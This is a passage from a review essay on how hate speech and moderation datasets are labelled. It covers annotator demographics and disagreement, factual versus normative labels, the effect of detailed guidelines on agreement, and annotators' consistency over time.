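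Some of that link is unsurprising. The scale measures beliefs such as the denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts is a complaint that there is no white history month. People who agree with the complaint are unlikely to call it racist. The annotators' own race mattered much less. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, compared with 3.59 for white annotators, and the two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were didn't differ significantly. The two groups also found the posts in African American English about equally offensive, which the researchers had not expected.

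In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people from a mix of races and political leanings rating each post. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberal ones did. A dataset labelled mostly by conservatives could therefore teach a classifier to flag more of those posts.

These results also pose a problem for perspectivists, because a dataset that keeps every view also keeps the views of people who see nothing racist in a racist post. In some groups of annotators, these will be the minority views that the dataset preserves. Perspectivists answer that separate labels at least make such views visible, whereas a single label may reflect them without anyone noticing. Sap and colleagues found tentative evidence of this in Perspective API, whose scores for anti-Black posts correlated better with the ratings of annotators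 who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they call the analysis a pilot.

Politics had almost no effect on ratings in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, but a clear effect in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), by Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues. They collected about 20 ratings for each of 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos, including at least six each from Democrats, Republicans and independents. Agreement was highest between Democrats and independents, with a kappa of 0.43. The two findings are compatible because Kumar and colleagues measured how often people call a comment toxic, and Democrats and Republicans could flag equally many comments but choose different ones. The YouTube comments were also unusually divisive,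 since the researchers had picked about half of them for containing the word "gun" or "abortion".

### Disagreement within communities

One reason to ask affected people is that they may understand a post better. Someone who uses a reclaimed slur (an insult that its former targets now use among themselves) may recognise a friendly use that an outsider would flag. The other reason is fairness, because these people are harmed both when an insult stays up and when a classifier removes their own harmless posts.

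Asking outsiders to imagine how these people feel is a poor substitute for asking them directly. Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked annotators to guess what supporters of the other parties would find offensive, and compared the guesses with those supporters' own answers. The guesses were inaccurate, and Republicans' guesses were the least accurate.

But affected people disagree with one another too. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs for Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. For each slur, six to nine members of the targeted community labelled 100 posts. They said whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech, first supposing that the writer belonged to the community and then that the writer didn't.

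Agreement was very low. When annotators assumed the writer belonged to the group targeted by the slur, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the three slurs. When they assumed the writer was an outsider, it was about 0.25 for two of the slurs and slightly below zero for the n-word. The highest alpha for any question was 0.33, on whether a post used the slur for women derogatorily.

The researchers recruited through organisations for people who work in AI, so the annotators don't represent their communities, and the researchers say they didn't intend them to. Some of the disagreement may also come from missing context. Annotators saw only the text, without the writer's profile or the rest of the conversation. One post joked about women wanting "a lemonade moment", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense. More context might have settled that case.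 Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest that personal history also contributes to disagreement.

Even this small sample casts doubt on the common shortcut of hiring one or two members of a community and treating their labels as the community's view. It also shows why a single score can fit one situation and not another. Perspective API scores a post from its text alone. For the n-word, the average gap between its score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.14 when they supposed that the writer was an outsider, but 0.42 when they supposed that the writer was Black.

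### Group averages and individual annotators

Differences between groups don't necessarily help predict what one person will think. Suppose that 25% of people who aren't LGBTQ+ would call a certain comment toxic. Multiplying the odds of that answer by 1.64 gives about 35% for LGBTQ+ people. The gap is large enough to matter for a platform with millions of users, but the best guess is still that any one person in either group would say "not toxic".

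In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether demographic traits help a model predict individual labels. The fallacy is to assume that a group's average describes each of its members. Using the ratings of 5,002 annotators from the dataset by Kumar and colleagues, they trained a model with a separate output layer for each annotator. Then they added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the annotators into random groups of the same sizes.

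Adding layers for the real groups didn't significantly improve the model's predictions. For men, for example, F1 was 68.0% without group layers, 67.7% with layers for the real gender groups and 67.6% with random ones. However, the model had already been trained on each annotator's own labels, so the experiment shows only that traits added little to those labels. Traits might still help with annotators whose labels weren't in the training data.

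*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model predicts individual annotators' labels better when given their age, gender, race and education. The model, Llama 3 8B, was trained on five datasets with 2,614 annotators in total. For annotators in the training data, these traits improved predictions a little, and an ID number improved them much more. The traits helped mainly with annotators whose combination of traits was unique, so the model was probably using the traits as another kind of ID. For new annotators, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

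The results may not hold for every kind of hate speech. Three of the five datasets are about intimacy, politeness and sentiment, and the 2023 experiment used a very broad idea of toxicity. Orlikowski and colleagues expected traits to matter more when posts attack the annotators' own group. They cite research that found, for example, that LGBTQ+ annotators tend to rate homophobic posts as more toxic.

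Using survey data, Kumar and colleagues adjusted the threshold at which Perspective API flags a comment. Choosing a threshold for each person improved accuracy by 86% on average, compared with only 22% when they chose one for each demographic group. These results support publishing individual labels, but they are also evidence against the idea that a few annotators with the right mix of demographic traits can represent everyone else.

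### Finding enough annotators

Few datasets have enough labels per post to represent a population. Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 78 give no information about the annotators' demographics, and only three report political leanings. The datasets in which every annotator labelled every post had at most seven annotators. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, chose four moderation datasets that publish separate labels. Three average just under six labels per post. The fourth averages 32, and its annotators were unanimous on only 0.5% of posts.

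Small panels are unreliable. If 60% of a platform's users would find the neighbour post hateful, a majority of three randomly chosen users would still label it "not hateful" 35% of the time. The figure is 32% with five users and 21% with 15. A perspectivist can fairly cite this as a reason to distrust majority labels, but separate labels from a small panel also give a poor estimate of public opinion. With five annotators, the share who say "hateful" will typically miss the true 60% by about 20 percentage points.

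Perspectivists have suggested several minimum numbers of annotators. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 for a yes-or-no question, so that a statistically significant majority can emerge. Five are too few by the usual 5% standard even if they all agree, since five coin tosses all come out the same about 6% of the time. In the medical experiments by Aroyo and Welty, the spread of answers stabilized at around 15 workers per sentence. Kumar and colleagues compromised on five because of cost.

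Collecting many labels per comment is expensive. Weerasooriya and colleagues paid annotators ten cents per comment, so 20 annotators cost two dollars. At that rate, a million comments would cost two million dollars in wages alone. Plank hypothesizes that datasets could be smaller if each post had more labels, because the spread of answers contains extra information.

More annotators won't help if they all come from the same place. Before setting quotas, Weerasooriya and colleagues recruited an ordinary crowd that was 66% Democrats and 23% Republicans. All the annotators in that study, and in the studies by Sap and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, were in the United States. A global platform can learn very little from their labels about its users in India or Nigeria.

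### Telling opinions from mistakes

One of the four annotators who found the neighbour post harmless may have misread it or clicked at random. A descriptive label can't be checked against a rule, so often only the annotator knows whether the label was a mistake.

Aroyo and Welty first set aside the least clear sentences, so that workers who were given many of them don't look careless. They then flag workers who regularly differ from the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker either. They report that these measures are more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers.

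That figure comes from annotation tasks such as the medical one, where careful readers usually give similar answers. On hate speech, the method could remove the people perspectivists want to hear from. If a group of annotators includes only one member of a targeted community, that person may often disagree with everyone else. Including several annotators from the community would reduce the risk, which is another reason the number of annotators matters.

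Attention checks avoid this problem because they don't depend on the labels. Kumar and colleagues ended their survey by asking participants which word it had used throughout ("toxic"). Such checks can remove people who aren't reading, but they can't catch a careful annotator's occasional mistake. Plank recommends also collecting annotators' reasons and any doubts they have. Basile and colleagues list separating opinion from error as an open problem and don't assume it is always possible.

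### When a platform has to choose

A platform has to remove the neighbour post or leave it up, even if the dataset keeps several labels for it. Perspectivists reply that this decision can wait until after the labels are collected. A classifier can predict how different annotators would answer, and the platform can then choose whose answers count, as in the "jury" system designed by Gordon and colleagues. The platform would have to make that choice openly instead of leaving it to whoever signed up to label posts.

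But choosing a jury and a voting rule also sets a kind of policy, one that users would find hard to follow. Someone who wants to quote an insult in order to condemn it can check a written policy for an exemption, but can't check beforehand how a simulated jury will vote on the post.

Some disagreements don't need one decision for everyone. When participants in the survey by Kumar and colleagues didn't want to see a comment, they wanted it banned for everybody 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, a personal filter would have been enough. Thirty percent of participants wouldn't have removed any of the comments they rated, including some who had called a comment "extremely toxic". A platform that treats "toxic" labels as votes for removal would therefore misread many of its annotators.

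Perspectivists also reply that using a policy still requires choosing whose view to follow. Kirk and colleagues admitted that this applies to their own criteria. Wang and colleagues note that Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic speech. Such a change can make a forbidden post permitted without altering how trans users feel about it. Basile and colleagues want anyone using a classifier to ask whose opinion it relies on. With majority-vote labels, it is the opinion of most of the annotators who happened to label the post, and with policy-based labels, it is that of whoever wrote the rule.

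Defenders of prescriptive labels can accept this. Somebody has to set a platform's rules, and that person's authority doesn't depend on holding a typical view. But that authority doesn't make the rules good, and descriptive labels can show the rules' author which annotators object to which posts. If most Black annotators wanted a platform to leave up friendly uses of a reclaimed slur, for example, its policy team could exempt those uses.

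## The case for asking directly whether a rule is broken

A policy team that has exempted quoted insults still has to decide what to ask annotators. It could ask them only whether a post contains an insulting generalisation about national origin and whether the writer condemns it, then have a program work out from their answers whether the post breaks the rule. Asking only for these facts looks more objective than asking for a verdict, and it should give the same result if the program applies the rule correctly.

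In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to report that an item had a forbidden feature than to say that it broke a rule against that feature. Classifiers trained on verdicts computed from these feature reports flagged too many violations. The researchers conclude that a classifier meant to judge violations as people do should be trained on people's direct answers about whether a rule is broken.

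### Factual and normative labels

A factual label is a verdict computed from annotators' answers about whether an item has listed features. A normative label is an annotator's direct answer to whether the item breaks a stated rule. Annotators who give normative labels don't say whether they approve of the rule.

Balagopalan and colleagues call factual labels "descriptive". They apply the term to both of the approaches that Röttger and colleagues describe, because both ask annotators to assess facts, even if the facts are subjective. This is hard to accept for prescriptive labelling, because Röttger's prescriptive annotators gave one overall answer about whether a post met the criteria. Röttger and colleagues did not ask them about each criterion separately or compute a verdict afterwards. Even the control group, whose short definition had two numbered parts (the post is abusive, and it targets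 a protected group), gave a single answer. In these respects, prescriptive labels are closer to normative ones.

A prescriptive annotator judges whether a post fits a definition, while a normative annotator judges whether somebody broke a rule. Röttger asked annotators for "objective judgments" in a prompt that mentioned no rule or consequence. An annotator might agree that a post fits a definition of hate speech but hesitate to call it a violation. To test this, researchers would have to give two groups the same criteria and change only the final question. Balagopalan and colleagues didn't do this, so their results don't show that prescriptive labels are too harsh.

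Many datasets fall into this untested middle. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three native speakers labelled each tweet "hate", "offensive" or "neutral", using definitions based on the platform's policy. They gave a single verdict on each tweet, but they chose a category rather than judging whether the tweet broke a rule.

### Four invented rules

Balagopalan and colleagues wrote a rule for each of four settings, after looking at real dress codes, school meal policies, pet policies and forum guidelines. An item breaks the rule if it has any of three features.

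| Setting | Items | Forbidden features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text or graphics; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meals | Photos of food | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pets | Photos of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comments | Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language |

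Each setting had 2,000 items. The researchers picked items in which at least one forbidden feature could arguably be present, so doubtful cases are probably more common than on a real forum.

They recruited 3,373 workers in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the factual condition, workers answered yes or no about each of the three features without seeing the rule. A worker who answered "yes" only to obscene language would have unknowingly produced a verdict of "violation". In the normative condition, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition, giving 40,000 verdicts per condition in every setting.

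Each worker could take part in only one condition per setting. The researchers filled the conditions by releasing batches of work one after another, which is a weaker design than random assignment. They report that the difference between conditions remained when they controlled for demographics, although they had demographic data for only some of the workers.

### How far apart the labels were

For each item, the researchers compared the share of workers in each condition whose answers amounted to "violation". The mean absolute difference was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets.

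Some of that difference is chance. If each worker had a 50% chance of producing a "violation" whichever question he got, two groups of 20 would still differ by about 12.5 points on average. The 10-point figures for clothing and comments are therefore not very informative on their own.

The average signed difference is better evidence, because random differences in opposite directions cancel out. The factual share was significantly higher in all four settings, by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets and by less than 8 points for clothing and comments.

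When the researchers tested each item separately, the two conditions differed significantly on 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments. At the usual 5% threshold, a test could flag up to 5% of comments even if the question made no difference. But with 20 workers in each condition, the test misses quite large gaps, such as ten workers calling a comment a violation in one condition and five in the other. The 3.5% is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

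For meals, the question mattered most on contentious items, defined as those with at least 20% disagreement among the factual labels. The conditions differed significantly on 63% of these items. For comments, the question mattered more on uncontentious items. The conditions differed on 4.9% of uncontentious comments and 3.5% of all comments, so the figure for contentious comments must have been below 3.5%.

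Part of the overall gap could come from the way the program combines the answers. One "yes" out of three is enough for a violation, so careless answers add up. If workers wrongly said "yes" to each feature 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items (1 − 0.95³) would be labeled violations. But this can't explain the whole gap, because 11 of the 12 features, taken one at a time, also got more "yes" answers in the factual condition. For example, Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* reports that workers judging the comments more readily described a text as making negative remarks about traits such as race or religion than as breaking the forum's rule against such remarks.

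### Context, wording and order

A skirt that looks short in an office may look ordinary at a party. Workers who knew the dress code also knew that it was for an office or school, which might explain the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore added a third condition, in which workers answered the factual questions but were told what the answers were for. Workers in the comment setting, for example, were told that the purpose was to judge whether a text was "respectful".

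The gap between factual and normative labels remained. For meals and pets, the extra context did not significantly change the factual labels. For comments, it raised the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%. Perhaps the word "respectful" made workers stricter, since a comment can be disrespectful without being obscene or threatening.

The experiment does not fully rule out the context explanation, because these workers learned the purpose but didn't see the rule. Workers in the normative condition both knew the rule and had to judge whether it was broken. A condition in which people read the rule but answer only the factual questions would have separated the effect of knowing the rule from the effect of judging under it.

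Two smaller checks changed the form of the question. In one, workers said whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated the rule. In the other, they judged the features before giving their verdict instead of afterwards. Neither change made a significant difference. The second result suggests that judging the features first, as workers in the factual condition did, doesn't by itself make people harsher. Both checks used only a subsample, so they could have missed small effects.

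### What the classifiers learned

The researchers then trained classifiers on each kind of label, using ResNet-50, a standard image model, for the photos and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They held back about 30% of the items and scored every classifier against the normative labels for those items. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and flagged more items that people had judged acceptable (false positives).

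In the team's experiments, training on factual instead of normative labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise to the normative data or removing 50% to 95% of it.

For comments, the researchers also compared the effect of better labels with that of a larger model. Switching ALBERT from factual to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.54 points, while keeping the factual labels and replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT raised it by only 2.12. This is weak evidence that better labels help more than a larger model, because the researchers found no statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests, and which of the two models did better changed from one training run to the next.

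Training on factual labels increased flagged violations more clearly than it reduced accuracy. In a preliminary analysis, the comment classifier trained on factual labels flagged more comments than the one trained on normative labels, by about 13 percentage points for comments that mention men and about 15 points for those that mention women. The comment labels themselves differed by less than 8 points. The gap probably grew because a classifier has to turn a probability into a yes or no. If 11 of 20 workers call a comment a violation in one condition and 9 of 20 do in the other, the shares differ by only 10 points, but the more likely answer changes from "violation" to "no violation".

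The scoring also favours normative labels, because the test set uses them. Wherever the two kinds of label differ, a classifier that has learned the factual one is marked wrong. If the test set had used factual labels, the ranking might well have been reversed. The accuracy results matter to a platform only if it agrees that people's direct verdicts are the right standard.

### The benefit of the doubt

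Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether it breaks a rule. A wrong verdict of "violation" may harm someone, while a wrong answer to a factual question is only an inaccurate description.

Annotators could answer the factual and normative questions differently because they may weigh mistakes differently for each. Suppose an annotator thinks that a wrong "violation" is *c* times as bad as a wrong "no violation". To minimize expected harm, she should say "violation" only if she puts its probability above *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong "violation" is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. An annotator who is 60% sure that a comment is obscene would then answer "yes" to the factual question, using the first threshold, but "no" to the normative one, using the second.

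The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the pattern across the four settings very well. If workers were worried about harming people, they should have been most lenient about outfits and comments, where they were judging what a person wore or wrote, but the gap was largest for plates of food and dogs. The mismatch doesn't refute the explanation, because the settings differ in other ways and features such as "high sugar content" are hard to judge from a photo. In *Study*, Zewe's article for MIT News, Balagopalan says the team didn't explicitly test why the gap exists.

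Another possibility is that people consider a rule's purpose. Someone might agree that a dog is large but see no problem with keeping it in a flat because it is old and calm. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models' verdicts on rule violations depend on both a rule's text and its purpose, in line with human intuitions. An annotator who only lists features has no purpose to consider. But if this explanation is right, direct verdicts should sometimes be harsher than computed ones, because an item can defeat a rule's purpose without having any of the listed features.

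### Whether the lenient verdict is the right one

Balagopalan and colleagues argue that the normative label is right for a system meant to automate human judgement, because it records the judgement people actually reach. They point out that juries don't usually report their factual findings before their verdict, and that justices of the US Supreme Court vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons. But they leave open whether this is the best way to judge, particularly when the facts are ambiguous.

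A defender of prescriptive labels could object that the invented rules leave no room for leniency. If a rule bans obscene language and a comment contains it, an annotator who lets the comment pass has made a mistake that an expert should correct.

The results don't show individual annotators making that mistake, however. Different people answered the two questions, and those in the normative condition also reported fewer forbidden features. They may have applied the rule consistently but used a stricter idea of what counts as "obscene" or "large", which the rules didn't define. If the pet policy had forbidden dogs over 20 kilograms and annotators had been given each dog's weight, they would have had few doubtful cases to be lenient about. Detailed annotation guidelines are meant to make hate speech rules similarly precise, so they might shrink or even remove the gap between factual and normative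 labels. The experiment didn't test this, because none of its rules came with such guidelines.

Real policies also have exemptions, which the invented rules lacked. Suppose annotators answer only whether the neighbour post contains an insulting generalisation about people's national origin. It does, so the program will mark it as a violation unless its builders also asked annotators whether the writer condemns the remark. Annotators who judge directly whether the post breaks the rule can consider an exemption without being asked about it separately. This is probably the best practical argument for normative labels in content moderation, though it is based on how policies work, not on the experiment.

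Leniency also harms the people insulted by a hateful post, who have to put up with it when annotators give its writer the benefit of the doubt. Annotators might be more lenient with some writers than with others. Balagopalan and colleagues reasonably say that prejudice against protected groups can't explain their results for meals and dogs, but such prejudice could still affect direct verdicts on posts about immigrants or trans people.

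### Evidence from other experiments

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, or a version that uses a real platform's policy. The closest independent experiment on hate speech varied the layout of the questions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They gave everyone the same definitions and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. The share of labels that were "hate speech" was 26.8% when both options appeared on one screen, and 33.5% when people went through all their tweets for hate speech before going through them for offensive language.

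Layout alone thus moved hate speech labels by almost seven points, about as much as the average gap between factual and normative labels for comments could have been. This makes it more plausible that the question asked affects the labels. It also makes the gap for comments harder to interpret, because the two forms differed in layout as well as meaning: the normative form began with an overall verdict, while the factual form had only the three questions about features.

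Kern and colleagues also trained a classifier on the labels from each layout and tested it on the labels from all five. Classifiers did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so a change of several points in the labels doesn't always reduce accuracy. This is another reason to be cautious about the accuracy figures for comments, though it doesn't contradict the large losses for meals and pets, where the labels differed much more.

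Crowd workers may also judge differently from professional moderators, who apply the same policy every day. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) used verdicts from trained policy raters, and its researchers re-checked 500 of those verdicts. They thought at most 2% of the comments marked as violations might be acceptable, but 8% of the cleared comments might break one of the study's four policies. Raters would make errors in that direction if they gave comments the benefit of the doubt. But the researchers caution that they are not trained raters and sometimes lacked the context to judge a comment. Zewe reports that Balagopalan's team wants to repeat its study with experts such as doctors and lawyers.

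### Collecting verdicts and reasons together

One clear advantage of factual labels is that builders can use them to compute new verdicts when the policy changes. If the forum stopped forbidding obscene language, a program could ignore the answers about obscenity and produce new verdicts for all 2,000 comments. Those verdicts would probably still include too many violations, since people also over-report the other features, at least compared with their direct judgements.

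Normative labels offer some of the same flexibility if builders also ask for reasons, as Balagopalan and colleagues did, much as Kirk and colleagues recorded types of sexism. Workers took longer to give direct verdicts, so the researchers paid slightly more for them, but all three conditions of the comment study cost only about $5,600 before tax, or just under five cents per verdict. Annotators would need much more time to apply a policy as long as Meta's.

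The researchers suggest that builders who already have a large set of factual labels train the classifier further on a small number of normative ones. They haven't tested how many it would take. They also recommend that anyone who uses a classifier to judge violations test it on normative labels collected for that purpose. A forum, for example, would show people its rules and a sample of its comments, ask which comments break the rules, and check whether the classifier flags many more.

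## How much disagreement detailed guidelines remove

People who know a forum's rules can still disagree about which comments break them. Supporters of prescriptive labels expect detailed annotation guidelines to remove much of this disagreement. The most direct evidence that guidelines can do this comes from a small experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

### An experiment with disputed tweets

The researchers took 200 tweets from the dataset by Davidson and colleagues, all of which had split the original three annotators two to one. Half had a "hateful" majority and half had a "not hateful" one. The researchers then recruited 60 crowd workers in the UK and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. They mixed the groups because they wanted plenty of disagreement and assumed that mixed groups would produce more. All 60 workers labelled all 200 tweets.

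The first group answered the descriptive question about their personal feelings. The second answered the prescriptive question using detailed guidelines, and the third answered it using only the short two-part definition. The third group was needed to tell whether the detail in the guidelines mattered or just the request to apply criteria.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance agreement |
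|---|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 | 67% |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 71% |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 | 68% |

The detailed guidelines cut disagreement by roughly three quarters, from about 26% to 6%. For comparison, 20 people who split 17 to 3 on every tweet would have an average disagreement of 27%, and a single dissenter on every tweet would give 10%. The short definition didn't reduce disagreement. The people who had it disagreed about much the same tweets as the people giving personal views, so they were probably relying on their own opinions.

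A kappa of 0.20 looks strangely low for people who agree 74% of the time. The reason is that their chance agreement was high. Röttger and colleagues don't report chance agreement, but it follows from the other two figures if "average agreement" means the share of pairs that agree:

chance agreement = (0.739 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.674

The group's chance agreement was 0.674, about what you'd expect when four in five labels are the same (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Its observed agreement was 0.739, which is 0.065 above chance out of a possible 0.326, so kappa was 0.065 ÷ 0.326 ≈ 0.20. Chance agreement was similar in all three groups, so differences in the mix of labels can't explain why kappa was so much higher with detailed guidelines.

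The same calculation suggests that the tweets' original labels, each decided by a two-to-one vote, were a poor guide to how 20 other people would label them. Half the tweets had a "hateful" majority and half didn't. If about four in five of the new labels were the same, whether "hateful" or not, then at least about three in ten of them must contradict the original majority.

Röttger and colleagues call the experiment illustrative, and it tested only one set of guidelines. Other guidelines might reduce disagreement much less. Perhaps many of the tweets raised the same question, such as whether a slur used casually counts as hate, and one rule answered it. The prompts in the paper's appendix also show another difference between the two groups that applied criteria. The researchers told only the group with detailed guidelines to disregard their own feelings. That instruction probably doesn't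 account for most of the drop in disagreement, but the experiment's design can't rule it out.

The researchers also didn't check whether the labels people agreed on were correct under the guidelines, and they didn't train a classifier on any of the labels. Because they picked disputed tweets, the three-quarters figure may not hold for ordinary posts, many of which are so plainly harmless that annotators agree without guidelines.

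### Definitions without detailed rules

An earlier study, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017), also found that a definition alone does little to reduce disagreement. The researchers first labelled German tweets about the refugee crisis themselves, with two of them assigned to each tweet. They knew the published definitions of hate speech, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38. They then asked 56 internet users to judge 20 tweets. Twenty-five of the users saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Across both groups and three questions, alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29, and the definition didn't consistently raise it.

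A definition of hate speech can change people's opinions without making them agree more with one another. People who saw the definition wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% for those who didn't. Those who saw it also gave the same answer to "Is this hate speech?" and "Should Twitter ban it?" in all but 18 of 500 cases.

These results fit with those of the later experiment. Under Twitter's rule, users could not "directly attack or threaten" people on the basis of, for example, ethnicity or religion. Ross and colleagues give the example "the refugees will live off our money", which is a generalisation and perhaps unfair, but it is unclear from the rule whether it is an attack. The short definition in the later experiment also left "abusive" undefined. Ross and colleagues concluded that annotators need clear-cut criteria, which the group with detailed guidelines had.

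Making a definition longer doesn't seem to remove much disagreement. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 people in the United States rate news articles for four kinds of bias. For each kind, people received one of three definitions, in either a short version or a long one that added explanation and examples. Agreement (alpha) was 0.40 with the long versions and 0.35 with the short ones. The kind of bias made much more difference, with an alpha of 0.56 for political bias and 0.11 for gender bias.

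Changing the idea behind the definition moved the ratings much more than changing its length. Average ratings of "linguistic bias", on a scale from 1 to 6, were 3.77 when the definition was about biased word choice and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. The comparison with hate speech guidelines isn't exact, because Wessel and colleagues asked for people's opinions and didn't give them rules for difficult cases. Such rules may well be the part of detailed guidelines that produces agreement, but none of these studies tested them separately.

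### Agreement on the wrong label

Annotators can agree on a label that the guidelines don't support. When Kirk and colleagues tested an untrained crowd, the majority chose the wrong label for 96% of the comments that weren't sexist. Checking only the posts that annotators disagree about will miss many such errors.

In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a study of anxiety rather than content moderation, Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues also checked the labels that annotators had agreed on. Two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic posts containing a word for "anxiety" into six categories, including personal worry, political worry, jokes and a catch-all, and agreed on 511 posts. Two of the researchers then reviewed all 1,000 posts against the same guidelines and changed 120 of the 511 agreed labels, almost a quarter.

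Annotators had put 96 of the 120 relabeled posts in the leftover category. The guidelines for that category and for political worry overlapped, as both seemed to cover news reports of political concern. The reviewers moved 57 of the 96 posts to political worry under the rule on news reports, so the overlap probably explains almost half of the 120 changes. Outside the leftover category, the reviewers changed only 24 of 322 agreed labels, or 7%.

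However, the 120 labels that the reviewers changed weren't all proven wrong. The reviewers had seen the original labels, which may have influenced them. When another annotator labelled 200 of the posts from the written guidelines, the labels matched the reviewers' on only 60.5% of them. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore call their final labels a consensus, not an independently replicated gold standard.

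The exact rate of shared errors probably won't carry over to hate speech, where annotators often have just two labels. But the study shows that sending only disputed posts to an expert, as Kirk and colleagues did, can miss errors that annotators share. The final review of every entry in CAD was slower but could catch them. Disputed posts may also need a label other than the two the annotators gave. In the Arabic study, reviewers chose such a label for 80 of the 489 disputed posts.

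### What remains after the guidelines improve

The kappa of 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues got is unusually high for this kind of work. Annotators for *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a dataset of toxic language, had detailed instructions and three rounds of training, but their alpha for toxicity was 0.56. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, annotators chose from three labels, and kappa was 0.50. The posts and label choices differ too much for an exact comparison, but dataset builders shouldn't count on reaching 0.78.

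A recent benchmark gives a better idea of how much disagreement remains after a team has worked on its guidelines. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) built seven datasets, none about moderation. For each dataset, ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items and raised questions about anything unclear. The researchers answered the questions and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten annotators then independently labelled each of 1,500 items.

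Kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.84 across the six datasets where it applies. It was lowest for a yes-or-no question about medical privacy and highest for sorting billing scenarios into 31 categories, so having few labels doesn't guarantee agreement. Ke and colleagues believe that any disagreement left after their procedure reflects the difficulty of the task. Some of it may instead come from gaps in the guidelines, since annotators working through 50 items are unlikely to run into every gap that matters for the other 1,450.

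Better guidelines can't settle some disagreements because the post lacks the necessary information. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators were unanimous about toxicity in only 66% of samples before discussion. One sample remained unresolved after discussion because nobody could tell what the speaker was calling a "monster". Annotators also struggled to distinguish a speaker's own toxic remarks from quotations and passages read aloud, including one from the Bible. A policy can exempt quotations, but the exemption is hard to apply when annotators can't tell whether a remark is a quotation.

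### Annotators who contradict themselves

One person can also give the same post different labels on different days. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked speakers of German and English to label 96 texts as hateful or not, then to label them again at least two weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check repeated their first label 74.5% of the time.

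The most consistent person repeated 91.6% of their labels and the least consistent 20%. Someone guessing between two answers would repeat about half their labels, so the person at 20% may have mixed up the answer options in one of the rounds, despite passing the attention checks. The researchers also switched half the texts from one language to the other between rounds. People were slightly more consistent on those texts, so translation doesn't explain why they changed their labels.

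Two people disagreed on 36% of the texts on average, while one person asked twice gave different answers on 26%. In a simple model, each person has a fixed chance of calling each text hateful and answers independently each time. If everyone had the same chances, two people would disagree as often as one person asked twice. Under this model, only the extra 10 percentage points would come from lasting differences between people.

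This estimate is rough because people who remember their first answers look more consistent than they are, while people who really change their minds look less consistent. But it suggests that much of the disagreement would remain even among people with identical views. It also weakens the case for treating a single descriptive label as a reliable record of someone's opinion. The majority label of the 22 annotators was steadier, staying the same for 88% of the texts.

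*Consistency is Key* (2023) found a similar pattern with 50 highly disputed tweets from a dataset of offensive language. Sixteen crowd workers agreed with one another 68% of the time and with their own earlier labels 74% of the time. In the simple model, lasting differences between workers would account for only 6 of the 32 percentage points of disagreement.

Neither study tested whether detailed guidelines make people more consistent. Abercrombie and colleagues gave annotators only a brief definition and two examples, to encourage personal views. They mention an earlier dataset on abusive language in which experts under closer supervision agreed with their own earlier labels with a kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.49 in the newer study. This suggests that closer supervision may help, but the texts and annotators also differed.

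### The sources of disagreement

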